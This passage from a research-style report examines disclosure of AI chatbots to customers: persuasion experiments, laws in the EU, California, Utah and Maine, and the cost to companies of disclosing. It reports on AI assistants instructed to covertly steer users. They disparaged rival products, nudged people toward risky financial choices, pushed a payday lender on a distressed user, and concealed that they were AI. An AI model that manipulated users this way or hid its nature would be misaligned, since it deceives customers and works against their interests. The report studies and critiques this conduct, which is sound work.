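The warning and labels lowered the share of readers who chose a sponsored book by 5.7 percentage points, a drop that could be due to chance. The true effect could plausibly be anything from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of one. Even a 12-point fall would leave nearly half the readers choosing a sponsored book. The labelled version also ran two weeks after the unlabelled one, so the two groups of readers may have differed slightly.

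The experiment didn't vary whether readers knew that the assistant was an AI. The warning and labels were a limited form of intent disclosure, but they had much less effect than the intent notice in the political experiment. One likely reason is that they showed which books were sponsored but not how the assistant would promote them. When Salvi and colleagues analysed the conversations, readers' choice of a sponsored book was most strongly associated with how the assistant treated the other books, which it described flatly or with discouraging caveats. A label on the sponsored book doesn't warn readers about that. Some assistants also presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

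### Were the readers worse off?

After choosing a book, readers could keep it or take $1 instead. Between 30% and 39% of each group kept the book, and the differences between groups were small enough to be due to chance. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the assistants had really convinced people, because people who had only given in to pressure would have taken the dollar more often.

This is weak evidence that persuasion did no harm. The books cost $7.40 on average, yet about two-thirds of readers preferred a dollar to the book they had picked, so most cared little about it. Their choice also didn't show whether another book would have suited them better. The sponsored books were a random selection, so they were on average as good as the rest, whereas a real sponsor might pay to promote a book that sells badly on its merits.

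The researchers then explained the purpose of the experiment, revealed which books were sponsored, and offered the same choice again. The share of readers keeping their book fell by 1.2 percentage points in the search group, which could be chance, by 3.2 points where the assistant only listed sponsored books first, and by about five points in each of the three groups that faced persuasion. Roughly one in seven readers in those three groups who had kept their book now gave it up. The fall was just as large among readers who had seen the warning and labels, which suggests they had learned much less from these than from the full explanation.

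Harm is easier to see when a bot steers people towards more expensive products. An article in ProMarket describes an AI assistant that suggested shoppers "invest just a bit more" when they asked for a black T-shirt under 15 euros. Users spent more, and they neither noticed the manipulation nor thought worse of the AI. Werner, Soraperra and Calvano had already shown that chatbots could shift shoppers' choices unnoticed (*Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection*, 2024).

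### Knowing enough to resist

More detailed disclosure can protect people better. In the experiment on manipulative advice in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, 488 people consulted a bot secretly pursuing a harmful goal, such as nudging someone who asked about managing money towards high-risk decisions. Without disclosure, their beliefs moved 15.3 points towards the bot's goal. When the interface flagged each manipulative tactic and the hidden incentive behind it, their beliefs moved only 3.3 points. Because the bot's goals were harmful, this reduction is clearer evidence of protection than a smaller shift on a political question.

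However, the interface got its information from the bot's own plan for each reply. When the researchers asked a language model to identify the tactics from the text of the conversation alone, its answers barely agreed with those of human annotators. For now, customers can get this kind of warning only if the company running the bot supplies the information, and that company may have written the instructions that the warning would expose.

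Customers who suspect that a recommendation is sponsored can still try to get around it. In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) instructed twelve language models to favour sponsored products. When the user's message asked for a neutral comparison table first, sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1.0% across ten open models, and from 53.0% to zero across two older OpenAI models. Without that request, the OpenAI models promoted a payday lender to a user in financial distress in all 200 trials. The study involved no real shoppers, and a company could instruct its bot to slant the table. Still, the request takes only one sentence, and a customer is more likely to make it if she knows that the bot is meant to sell her something.

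### Resisting good advice

Warnings can also make people reject advice that would have helped them. Ballot and colleagues' bot argued against conspiracy theories, so the people who knew it was an AI kept more of their false beliefs. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had ChatGPT correct economic misconceptions held by 2,144 Americans. A warning that ChatGPT was biased against their party made the correction 28% less effective. Among people who had held the misconception strongly, the share who abandoned it completely fell from 34.4% to 22.1%.

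Ideally, disclosure would help customers tell good advice from bad. *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026) offers a hint of this. Differences between styles of advice showed up most clearly when people believed the advice came from an AI. When they believed it came from an expert, they responded mainly to how readable it was. Accurate labels improved people's judgment of the advice only modestly, but false labels distorted it. If the same holds on the phone, customers who mistake a bot for a human adviser scrutinize its advice less than they should.

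The intent notice on the political chatbot looks less selective. Its estimated effect was to reduce persuasion on all 60 issues, as if people had become more resistant in general. A shop's customers might likewise turn down a sponsored product even if it was the best one for them.

### What each disclosure costs the company

Suppose a sponsor pays an online bookshop $1 each time a customer chooses a sponsored book. At the rates in the book experiment, an assistant that only lists sponsored books first earns $26.80 per hundred customers, and one that persuades earns $61.20. If customers already know that the assistant is an AI, an identity notice probably costs the shop almost nothing. The warning and "Sponsored" labels cost the shop at most $5.70 on the experiment's central estimate. A notice that halved the effect of persuasion, as in the political experiment, would cost $17.20.

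The shop therefore has little reason to oppose a rule that makes it disclose the bot's identity, but good reason to oppose one that makes it disclose the bot's intent. Disclosing intent could also hurt its reputation. In the political experiment, people who saw the bot's instructions thought the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it, while the identity notice alone had neither effect. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) found a similar pattern among 179 chatbot users, who rated replies with undisclosed advertising as more credible and helpful than the control replies, but found the chatbot less trustworthy and more intrusive once the advertising was disclosed. Even with the disclosure, about half noticed no ads.

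On sales alone, the shop would do better to label the promoted books and let the assistant argue for them than to hide the sales pitch in the conversation. The subtle assistant would earn the shop $40.70 per hundred customers, compared with $55.50 when persuasion came with a warning and labels. Subtlety did make the promotion harder to detect, which could matter to a shop that feared exposure.

Customers may mistake a bot for a person on the phone, so telling them it is a bot might protect them more there, but it also costs the company more.

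### Other reasons to identify the bot

Identity disclosure can be useful even if it doesn't make people harder to persuade. It lets a customer who doesn't want to deal with a machine leave before the conversation starts or ask for a person. In *Deploying Chatbots in Customer Service* (2025), 400 people described a recent customer service episode, and their accounts suggested that chatbots were quicker to reach but resolved fewer requests than human agents. A customer might therefore be happy to check a delivery date with the bot but prefer to wait for an employee when disputing a bill.

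Customers may also want to decide how much to tell a machine. *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design* reports that drivers in the freight experiment were more likely to disclose information to bots with human-like cues. Knowing that they are talking to a chatbot lets customers decide how much to say, though it won't necessarily make them more guarded. The skincare customers answered more questions when they knew.

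Some people also believe that customers simply have a right to know who they are dealing with. An announcement serves these purposes only if it tells customers something they hadn't already worked out, so it again matters more on the phone than in a chat window that everyone recognises as a bot.

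## What the law requires, and whether it changes the incentive

In the European Union, nearly every AI bot that talks to consumers must now identify itself, even in chat windows where most customers have already recognised it. American rules vary more and cover fewer cases. Some apply only if a reasonable customer would take the bot for a person, Utah's generally applies only when the customer asks, and California's oldest rule requires proof that the company meant to deceive. Several of these laws carry penalties large enough to make hiding a bot unprofitable if regulators catch enough of the companies that do it.

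### The European duty

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act has required providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with AI. A provider is a company that develops a system, or has one developed, and sells it or puts it to use under its own name. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) count a company that builds a chatbot for its own use as a provider. If a shop uses another company's finished chatbot, the duty falls on the chatbot's maker. A shop that modifies the bot, for example by training it on new data, and then runs it under its own name becomes a provider too. It is less clear whether a new instruction, such as one to pose as a person, would count as a modification.

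That gap could matter, because a single instruction can stop most models from disclosing that they are AI. The Commission expects a provider's bot to keep informing people that it is AI, no matter who deploys it. It also encourages the makers of the underlying models to build in ways of identifying AI, but Article 50 doesn't require this.

The bot must identify itself as AI no later than the first interaction, so a European lender couldn't legally wait until the end of the call, as some of the Chinese lender's bots did. For phone calls, the Commission suggests a spoken statement such as "This is an AI-powered assistant". A tone alone is not enough, nor is a line in the terms and conditions or a vague word like "assistant". The freight platform's wording might also fail, because its bot introduced itself as AI and then as "the dispatcher", and the Commission warns against human-like representations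 that may mislead.

One notice is usually enough. But for financial advice, insurance and complaints, the Commission thinks periodic reminders will probably be necessary. These could harm a company more than the opening announcement, since trust in the pizza experiments fell most when the bot mentioned during the chat that it was a machine. A bot must also disclose what it is whenever someone asks. An agent that makes bookings or negotiates for someone must disclose whom it is acting for, as Duplex partly did when it said it was calling "for a client".

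The article makes an exception where a reasonably well-informed and observant person would find it obvious that they are dealing with AI. The Commission limits this to cases with "almost no doubt left". Code assistants for professional programmers qualify. A bot open to the general public usually won't, because its users may include children, elderly people and others who find it harder to tell. A shop can't skip the notice by showing that 98% of its customers recognise the bot. But the Act doesn't cover simple rule-based replies, so a pizza bot that works only through menu buttons might not need a notice.

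Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, national authorities will do most of the enforcement. The EU's AI Office handles only bots whose maker also supplies the underlying model, and those built into very large platforms or search engines.

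### California's bot law of 2019

California passed its first bot law in 2018, and it took effect in 2019. The law, *Business and Professions Code section 17941*, makes it unlawful to use a bot online "with the intent to mislead the other person about its artificial identity". It applies only if the company also meant to deceive the person about the content of the communication in order to encourage a sale or influence a vote. A company that discloses the bot is not liable.

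These conditions exclude most of the hidden bots in the experiments. The law covers bots on websites and apps, so it probably doesn't apply to phone calls. Even online, a company could hide a bot to avoid losing sales and still tell the customer nothing false about the product. A prosecutor would then have to argue that the bot's identity was part of the content of the communication.

An older state rule covers some phone calls. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 410 (Wilson)* (2025), a company that uses an automatic dialling and announcing device must first have a natural, unrecorded voice introduce the call and ask whether the person agrees to hear a prerecorded message. The introduction must also mention any artificial voice. But the rule may not cover a bot that composes its replies during the call, because those replies aren't obviously a "prerecorded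 message".

In 2025 the state assembly passed AB 410, which would have replaced the intent test with a requirement that every bot identify itself before any interaction and answer truthfully when asked. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also proposed an express enforcement mechanism, which the 2019 law lacked, and an amended draft of the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025) set a penalty of $1,000 per violation. The bill stalled in committee that August.

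### AB 1609

California's next attempt, AB 1609, became law on 28 September 2026 and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Under the text in CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026), a large private business must not represent that a customer service chatbot is human. If a reasonable person would probably take the bot for a human, the business must clearly disclose that it isn't, in the medium the customer is using. A prosecutor doesn't have to prove intent.

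The law also requires these businesses to let customers ask for a person during business hours. The business must make a good-faith effort either to connect them within 15 minutes or to give them an appointment within one business day. A company can meet the good-faith standard by taking commercially reasonable measures designed to achieve compliance. That defence covers only access to staff, so it doesn't excuse a company that passes its bot off as human.

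Only public prosecutors can sue. The penalty is up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one. The law applies to businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue nationally, and it exempts hospitals' healthcare communications, credit-reporting agencies and some regulated phone and water services. It covers sales as well as support. But it defines a customer by the address on their account, so it is unclear whether it protects someone who gets a cold call and has no account.

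Business groups mainly attacked the duty to provide staff. CalChamber's *AB 1609 (Zbur) Customer Service Chatbots* (2026), a letter from a coalition led by the state chamber of commerce, predicted "massive costs". The Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026) objected to a five-minute time limit. Both were responding to drafts from March 2026, and the legislature later relaxed the limit. It also narrowed the disclosure rule, which in an early draft applied to anyone operating a customer service chatbot available to a person in California. The final version applies only to large businesses.

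### Utah and Maine

Under Utah Code's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), most companies must disclose an AI only if a customer makes "a clear and unambiguous request" to know whether she is dealing with a human or an AI. But licensed professionals must disclose it at the start when a bot gives significant financial, legal or medical advice, or collects sensitive data.

Customers rarely make the kind of request that triggers the duty to disclose. Even among people told to find out whether they were talking to an AI, fewer than a third of the replies in *RealityTest* were direct questions. An indirect question such as "Are you married?" probably wouldn't trigger the duty. The law also covers only AI that generates unscripted replies, so it probably wouldn't have covered the lender's bot or the freight platform's.

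The Maine Legislature's *Required disclosure of use of artificial intelligence chatbot to engage in trade* (2025) bans using a chatbot in a way that may lead a reasonable consumer to believe she is dealing with a human, unless the company clearly tells her she is not. It covers speech as well as text, scripted bots as well as AI, and companies of any size. The company doesn't have to add a notice if the bot would be immediately obvious to everyone.

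The Maine Legislature's *Injunction; procedures* allows a penalty of up to $10,000 for each intentional violation, and the attorney general must prove the intent. Scripts and emails might prove it. Consumers can also sue, but the Maine Legislature's *Private remedies* allows this only if they lost money or property. A borrower who got exactly the loan the bot described might have no loss to show, even if she would never have taken it if she had known she was dealing with a machine.

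### Federal law

The Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive business practices throughout the United States. Under the test the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has used since 1983, a statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The FTC doesn't have to prove intent.

A bot that claims to be human to make a sale would be a fairly clear case of deception. Silence is harder, because the FTC would need to show that customers reasonably assumed the caller was a person. The drop in sales when a bot identifies itself would help the FTC prove that the omission was material. If a company hid its bot after its own test showed that disclosure lost four in five buyers, the test would be evidence against it, and the company could hardly argue that its customers didn't care.

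The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first breach of this ban unless the company has also broken an earlier order or a specific rule. Consumers can't sue under the Act. For a company with no previous order against it, the main risk is an investigation followed by an order to stop.

Robocall law is harsher, but it is aimed at calls made without consent. In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission ruled that AI-generated voices count as artificial voices under a 1991 law, which generally requires consent for such calls and lets recipients sue for $500 a call. Disclosing the AI doesn't make up for missing consent. A recipient may even learn from the disclosure that she has grounds to sue, which gives a company that calls without consent another reason to hide the AI.

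Congress has not overridden the state disclosure laws. *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (Broadband Breakfast, 29 November 2026) explains that the attempts so far have come from an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed FTC policy statement, none of which is a statute. The order, signed in December 2025, created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and cut off some broadband funding to states with AI laws deemed onerous. In July 2026 the FTC sought comment on its proposed statement, in which it argues that federal regulation overrides state laws such as Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflict. That argument applies less obviously to a duty to be truthful about a bot, since the FTC itself polices deception.

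The leading bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It would preserve state rules for companies that deploy AI, and the laws in California, Utah and Maine mostly apply to those companies. One sponsor, Lori Trahan, now wants the bill to leave in place any state law that is more protective. The bill's reach may depend largely on how broadly courts read "developer", according to Broadband Breakfast.

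States may also retreat without a ruling against them. In May 2026 Colorado replaced its AI Act with a weaker, notice-based law before any court had ruled on lawsuits from Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department. A separate U.S. Senate proposal would require call-centre agents to disclose immediately whether they are AI. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1609 (Zbur)* (2026) listed it among federal efforts that had not succeeded by June 2026.

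### Does the penalty outweigh the gain?

Consider a company whose bot phones customers and never mentions that it is a machine.

| Rule | Does the rule cover this bot? | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 50(1) | Yes, if it is an AI system | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| California, 2019 | Probably not, because the call isn't online | None in the law itself |
| California, AB 1609 | Yes, at large businesses, if a reasonable person would take it for a human | $10,000 per violation |
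| Utah | Usually only once a customer clearly asks | $2,500 per violation, and a court can order repayment |
| Maine | Yes, if a reasonable consumer might take it for a human | $10,000 per intentional violation |
| Federal deception law | Possibly, if silence misleads customers on a material point | Usually no fine for a first breach |

In the earlier worked example, hiding the bot earns an extra $1.30 a call if disclosure cuts sales by 13%, and $7.97 if it cuts them by 79.7%. A fine outweighs that gain if the fine multiplied by the chance of paying it is larger. If the fine is $10,000 a call, the company would have to expect to be fined for more than one call in 7,692 to outweigh the gain at 13%, or more than one in 1,255 at 79.7%.

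A single call will rarely lead to a fine, but a prosecutor who obtains a company's call records could cover thousands of calls in one case. If a court counted every call as a violation, 10,000 calls would expose a large business in California to almost $100 million in fines. If it treated the whole campaign as one violation, the maximum would be $5,000, while the company would have earned at least $13,000 by hiding the bot. AB 1609 doesn't specify how to count violations, and the count could matter more than the fine per violation.

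Utah's law barely reduces the incentive to hide AI agents, even with perfect enforcement. Under the earlier guess that 5% of customers become suspicious and 31% of those ask directly, a company would have to disclose on about 155 of every 10,000 calls. If those customers reacted like everyone else, the company would lose about $1,200 of the $79,700 it gains from hiding after the large fall, and keep more than 98%. Utah protects companies from enforcement if they disclose at the start and throughout, but a company gains little from that protection if its bot tells the truth when asked.

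Europe's fines apply to the company as a whole. Suppose a lender makes a million hidden calls a year and earns the same amounts per call, in euros. The table shows how likely a maximum fine would have to be each year to cancel the gain.

| Worldwide turnover | Maximum fine | Chance needed after a 13% fall in sales | Chance needed after a 79.7% fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| €500 million | €15 million | 8.7% | 53% |
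| €2 billion | €60 million | 2.2% | 13% |

In practice, deterrence would require a higher chance of a fine than this, because authorities must keep fines proportionate and will seldom impose the maximum. If the smaller company expected a fine of €1.5 million, the chance of paying it would have to be 87% to deter the company after the small fall, and even a certain fine wouldn't be enough after the large one. However, bad publicity would add to the cost of a fine, and if the company could use human staff instead, it could gain at most €2.90 a call by hiding the AI, as in the earlier example.

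The lower cap on fines for small companies weakens the deterrent even more. A company with €2 million in turnover faces a maximum fine of €60,000. If it makes 100,000 hidden calls a year, it gains €130,000 even after the small fall in sales. It would still profit if it paid the maximum fine every year, unless the authority also made it stop.

### What enforcement there has been

No fine under Article 50(1) seems to have become public in the four months since it took effect. That is too soon to conclude that authorities are ignoring it, but some countries were slow to prepare. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) cites a European Parliament briefing which found that only eight member states had notified the Commission of their single contact point for enforcement by March 2026, seven months after the deadline. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026), an article on a small news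 site, reports that the Commission sent its first information requests to more than 30 AI companies in September. According to the article, the letters concerned safety, security and copyright, so they aren't evidence that undisclosed bots are a priority.

AB 1609 can't have an enforcement record before January 2027. When it does, the number of fines will be a poor measure of compliance, because few fines could mean either that companies are obeying or that nobody is checking. An independent auditor could measure compliance by contacting a random sample of companies, noting whether each agent identified itself, and asking those that didn't whether they were bots. The auditor would then need the companies' records to check which of those agents were bots, since neither listeners nor detection software can reliably tell from one conversation.

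Unlike customers, regulators can demand records. They also don't have to find every case themselves, because the AI Act lets any person or company with grounds to suspect a breach complain to the authorities. A lender that discloses its own bot would have a strong motive to complain if it lost customers to a competitor that hides one, and the competitor's former employees may know exactly what its scripts say.

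### Would a common duty make honesty affordable?

The main economic argument for a mandate is that it stops honest companies from losing business to dishonest ones. This held in the earlier game between two lenders, where requiring both to disclose raised each one's profit, but that result depends on the game's assumptions about where customers go and how wary they become.

A disclosure duty that covers only some companies can reward the others for hiding their AI agents, which is the opposite of the effect argued for. If one of the two lenders is large enough for AB 1609 to cover and the other isn't, the large one must disclose and earns $6 a call, while the small one hides its AI agent and earns $11. Without the law, each would have earned $8. Maine's law avoids this problem by covering companies of every size. The AI Act also covers small companies, but it caps their fines at a lower amount,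 which weakens the duty.

Enforcement also has to become stricter as a law succeeds. If most companies obey, customers can reasonably assume that a caller who doesn't mention being a bot is a person. That helps companies with human staff, which otherwise struggle to prove their callers are human, but it also makes breaking the law more profitable. In the earlier lending example, a hidden bot made a sale on 12% of calls when half the customers suspected it was a bot, and on 20% when none did. A disclosed bot made a sale on 4%. At $50 a sale, the gain from hiding the bot rises from $4 to $8 a call once everyone trusts the law, so the expected fine would have to double.

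AB 1609's two duties conflict in a similar way, because customers who learn they are talking to a bot are more likely to ask for a person. If one in five did so and each request cost the company $3 in staff time, disclosure would cost another $0.60 a call, before counting any sales the staff made. In the case with the small fall in sales, the gain from hiding the bot would rise from $1.30 to $1.90 a call.

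Disclosure rules can hurt some people even when every company complies. A company with an excellent bot and no human staff loses sales to companies that employ people, and a start-up may not be able to afford a call centre. Call-centre workers stand to gain, which may help explain why a district of the Communications Workers of America sponsored AB 1609. Customers may pay more if companies go back to human callers. They also lose out if they turn down a useful product because they learn that the seller is a bot.

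The duty also does less for customers than its supporters may expect. Article 50(1) and the state laws require a bot to disclose that it is a bot, but not that the company has told it to push a particular product. In the political chatbot experiment, the bot was just as persuasive with an identity notice alone. A shop can comply with all these laws and still have its assistant steer customers towards whatever earns the shop most, unless other consumer or advertising rules prevent it.

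## Design choices that lower the cost of disclosure

A company that discloses its bot can choose the wording, the timing and the voice, and each may affect how many sales it loses. An easy way to lose fewer is to disclose so faintly that customers don't take it in, but this works only because they then don't know they are dealing with a bot.

A fair test of any design checks whether customers know they are dealing with a machine early enough to act on it, for example by hanging up, asking for a person or saying less, and whether they still know at the end. A company could ask one random sample of customers just before they decide, and another after the call, whether they are dealing with a person or a machine. It should also ask customers who deal with an undisclosed bot, since some of them recognise it without being told.

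The answers would also give a better measure of cost, the number of sales lost per customer informed. Suppose one announcement loses two sales per 100 calls and informs 80 customers who wouldn't otherwise have known, while another loses one sale and informs 20. The second loses half as many sales per call, but it loses five for every 100 customers it informs, compared with 2.5 for the first.

Hardly any of the experiments asked customers these questions, so most of the verdicts below are judgments from the design.

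| Design | Does she know in time to act? | Does she still know at the end? |
|---|---|---|
| Opening notice that adds the bot's skills or limits | Yes | Probably |
| Opening notice that explains why an AI is calling | Yes, if it says "AI" | Probably |
| Discount that shares the savings from automation | Yes, if the notice comes first | Probably |
| Notice that staff also take part | Yes, if the bot has identified itself | Mostly, but it can blur who is replying |
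| Offer of a person | Yes, and she has an alternative | Yes, if the offer stays open |
| Notice on a page before the chat | Only if she reads it | Uncertain |
| Disclosure after the conversation, before the decision | In time to refuse, too late to avoid the bot | Yes |
| Disclosure after the purchase | No, unless she can cancel | Yes |
| Opening notice followed by human-like speech | Yes | Doubtful |

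### Saying what the bot can and can't do

In an experiment by the Göttingen group that named the "chatbot disclosure dilemma", disclosure alone reduced trust, but the loss was smaller when the notice also described the bot's expertise or its weaknesses. Claiming expertise may reduce doubts about the bot's competence, and admitting weaknesses may lower users' expectations, making them easier to exceed.

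The experiment measured trust rather than sales, and the information was selective. A bot that mentions only its strengths could gain more trust than it deserves, even though customers know it is a bot. A bot that admits its limits is less likely to do so.

*Deploying Chatbots in Customer Service* tested transparency when participants' own time was at stake. They chose repeatedly between a live agent, who kept them waiting but always solved the problem, and a chatbot that answered at once but might fail and send them to the queue. They then had to experience three of their choices in real time.

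When each stage took about 20 seconds, people chose the bot more often if it admitted that it couldn't solve a problem than if it always offered a solution, right or wrong. The gap was five to ten percentage points in the choices where the bot saved time on average. When each stage took about 40 seconds, admitting this made no detectable difference, but stating the average total wait for each option raised the bot's share of choices by up to 20 percentage points. Everyone knew which option was the bot, so these results show how to make a disclosed bot more attractive but don't measure how much business a company loses by disclosing.

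### Saying why the company uses a bot

*Understanding and Improving Consumer Reactions to Service Bots* (Castelo, Boegershausen and colleagues, 2023) found that people rated identical service lower when a bot provided it, because they thought the company was cutting costs at their expense. The difference disappeared when the company shared its savings through a discount, and people rated the bot's service higher when it was clearly better than the staff's.

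A discount can be worthwhile even for a company that cares only about profit. In the earlier worked example, a 13% fall in sales costs the company $1.30 a call. If a discount won back all of those sales, the company could take up to $6.50 off each sale before accepting the loss became the better choice. But it would earn more by hiding the bot and charging full price. Castelo and colleagues measured ratings of the service and compared bots with people, so it isn't certain that a discount would win back sales lost to disclosure.

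A cheaper option would be to explain the benefit of using AI in one sentence. Grabe and Lübke (2025), in *Justification for AI Use*, registered a trial of this at the University of Cologne. A language-model bot was to phone 8,000 customers of a large technology company between 23 November and 18 December 2025 to arrange appointments. For half of them, it would add a sentence explaining why an AI was calling, for example that the customer could get an earlier appointment. The main outcome was whether the customer booked.

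Nearly a year after the calls were due to end, no results seem to be public. Any results may also be hard to interpret, because it's unclear from the registration whether the bot's standard greeting disclosed that the caller was an AI or gave only its name and the purpose of the call. If the greeting didn't disclose this, the extra sentence both discloses that the caller is an AI and justifies using one, so the trial can't separate the two effects.

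The company also assigned customers by day, so everyone it phoned on a given day heard the same greeting. If about half of customers book, a trial that assigned 8,000 people individually could reliably detect a difference as small as about three percentage points. The company's trial is less precise because it compares only 26 days. Even if differences between days accounted for 1% of the variation in bookings, the smallest detectable difference would roughly double.

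### Telling customers that staff also take part

Some chatbots have employees behind them who reply when the software can't. In *More Than a Bot?*, Gnewuch, Morana and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of telling customers about these employees. Their experiment covered 8,966 customers who used a telecoms company's website chat during two weeks in February 2019.

The bot always introduced itself as "Lisa, an automated chatbot". It answered a message itself if its confidence that it had understood the message was above 95%. Otherwise it passed the message to an employee, who answered in the same window. Some customers were told at the start that a human colleague would read and answer anything Lisa couldn't. Others were told only when an employee stepped in, some were told at both points, and some were never told.

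| When customers learned about the staff | Words per message | Staff replies per chat | Staff time per chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 7.12 | 0.74 | 0.64 minutes |
| At the start | 8.75 | 1.03 | 0.88 minutes |
| When an employee stepped in | 7.21 | 1.02 | 0.90 minutes |
| At both points | 8.90 | 1.26 | 1.05 minutes |

Customers who learned about the staff at the start wrote messages that were 23% longer, with fuller sentences in place of keywords. In a follow-up experiment with 288 people, those who knew about the staff cared more about making a good impression, which partly explained how they wrote. Gnewuch and colleagues argue that Lisa had trouble processing the longer messages and so passed more of them to employees, who sent 39% more replies. They estimate that telling customers about the staff raised the cost of employees' involvement by 38% to 70%, yet customers' problems were no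 more likely to be solved.

Message length can't be the whole explanation. Employees sent 38% more replies to customers who learned about the staff only when an employee stepped in than to customers who never learned, even though the two groups wrote messages of almost the same length. Perhaps customers asked more questions once they knew a person was there. Gnewuch and colleagues expect the extra work to shrink as chatbots improve. That seems likely for the part caused by longer messages, since current language models handle full sentences well, but less likely for the part caused by customers who want to keep talking to a person.

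All of these customers knew from the start that Lisa was a bot, but most of those who got no notice about the staff probably didn't know that employees might read their messages. Another 120 people watched recordings of a typical chat and rated how strongly they agreed that a human had been involved, on a seven-point scale. The average was 1.46 with no notice, 3.76 with the notice at the start and 6.17 with the notice when an employee stepped in. The later notice was clearer, but customers saw it only after writing the message that the employee was about to read. The notice at the start reached them before they wrote that message, but it could only say that a person might get involved.

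Mentioning staff can also make the original disclosure less clear. In the follow-up experiment, only a bot replied. Participants rated whether they were dealing directly with a chatbot (1) or a human (7), and the average rose from 2.24 with no notice about staff to 3.27 with both notices. Most people still thought it was a bot, but a company that mentions human colleagues should make clear which replies come from them.

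### Offering a person

Offering customers the choice of speaking to an employee makes the disclosure more useful, because they can act on it without giving up on the service. A warning that an employee may step in doesn't give them that choice.

When a company tells customers they can reach an employee also seems to matter. Gnewuch and colleagues describe an experiment by Huang and Dootson in which people imagined a chatbot failing them. People reacted more aggressively when the company waited until after the failure to mention that an employee was available than when it said so beforehand. In a survey by Gartner (2026), only 27% of customers said they would try a chatbot again after a bad first experience. Gartner advises companies to say clearly what the bot can do and to make it easy to see how to reach a person.

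Offering a human agent may not be enough if reaching one is slow. In *Deploying Chatbots in Customer Service*, people showed no preference between a bot and a live agent when both worked the same way, with 56 of 113 choosing the agent in one test and 49 of 100 in another. They avoided the bot mainly when it might fail and pass them to an agent, a reluctance that *Why Are Customers Averse to Service Chatbots?*, the published version of the study, calls "gatekeeper aversion". Fewer people chose the bot as the wait after a failure grew longer.

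The researchers therefore modelled a queue in which customers the bot had failed to help waited 10% less than those who went straight to an agent. More customers would try the bot first, and the company would save on staffing. The maximum saving ranged from 11.5% to 14.7% of staffing costs, depending on how often the bot succeeded. No company tested this queue on real customers.

Few customers may take up the offer. Only 3.3% of Lisa's chats contained an explicit request for an employee, although customers who had learned about the staff at the start were more likely to ask. If the same share of customers asked and each request cost $3, the company would spend about $0.10 per conversation. A prominent offer would probably prompt more requests, but if it prevented the whole $1.30 loss in the earlier example, it would save the company money until about 43% of customers asked for a person.

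None of these studies measured whether offering access to a person protects sales. A company could find out by disclosing its bot to every customer and adding "you can ask for a person at any time" for a random half. Large businesses in California will soon have to provide access to staff anyway, so mentioning it would add little expense. Repeating the offer would also remind customers that they are talking to a bot, perhaps without sounding like a warning.

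### Disclosing late

The lender lost fewer sales when its bot disclosed late. But a borrower who learns about the bot after agreeing to the loan can't use the information unless she can still cancel. A lender could give borrowers a day to withdraw at no cost and count how many did. If many withdrew, most of the sales saved by late disclosure would have been temporary.

Disclosure after the conversation but before the decision is harder to judge. The borrower can still refuse the loan, but she can't take back what she has told the bot, and she has lost the chance to ask for a person at the start. She may also feel awkward about backing out. To test this, the lender could follow the late disclosure with an easy way to decline, such as "would you like to go ahead, or shall a colleague call you tomorrow?" If sales then fell to the level seen with early disclosure, awkwardness was probably keeping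 customers from backing out. European law now rules out late disclosure anyway.

A notice before the conversation can also disclose the AI without reducing trust. In the pizza experiments by De Cicco and colleagues, average trust didn't fall when a page was shown before the chat. Anyone who read the page was informed in time, but customers often click past such pages, and an unread notice leaves trust unchanged because it doesn't inform anyone.

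### Sounding human after the announcement

At the freight platform, disclosure reduced drivers' responses, but having the bot use filler words and interjections roughly halved the drop. The bot announced itself first, so drivers heard the notice in time. They may no longer have believed it a minute later, because the bot then spoke like a person and called itself "the dispatcher".

Nobody asked the drivers whether they thought they were talking to a bot or a person, and their answers could completely change how to interpret the result. Suppose every driver understood the plain bot's announcement that it was a bot, but only half still believed the human-like bot's. The platform would then have lost about as many responses per informed driver with either bot, and the human-like speech would have reduced the total loss only by misleading people.

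*Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design* attributes the improvement to greater trust. Drivers may have found a fluent machine easier to deal with, which would be a real gain, or they may have trusted it because they took it for a person. The human-like features also lengthened conversations by about a quarter or more, which gave drivers more time to forget the announcement.

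Human-like design can also hurt a company commercially. Crolic, Thomaz and colleagues (2021) found in *When Humanlike Chatbots Miss the Mark in Customer Service Interactions* that angry customers were less satisfied with human-like chatbots and less inclined to buy from the company afterwards, because such bots raise unrealistic expectations. A company might therefore benefit from having its agent say "um" when offering a driver a load, but lose business if the agent does the same when handling a complaint.

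The platform could keep the filler words and have the bot repeat that it is an AI just before asking whether the driver will take the load. The reminder could be expensive, as it may have been for the pizza company. To find out, the platform could give the reminder to a random half of drivers and ask all drivers at the end of the call whether they had spoken to a person or a machine. If more drivers in the reminded half answered correctly and just as many took the load, the bot could sound human without misleading them.
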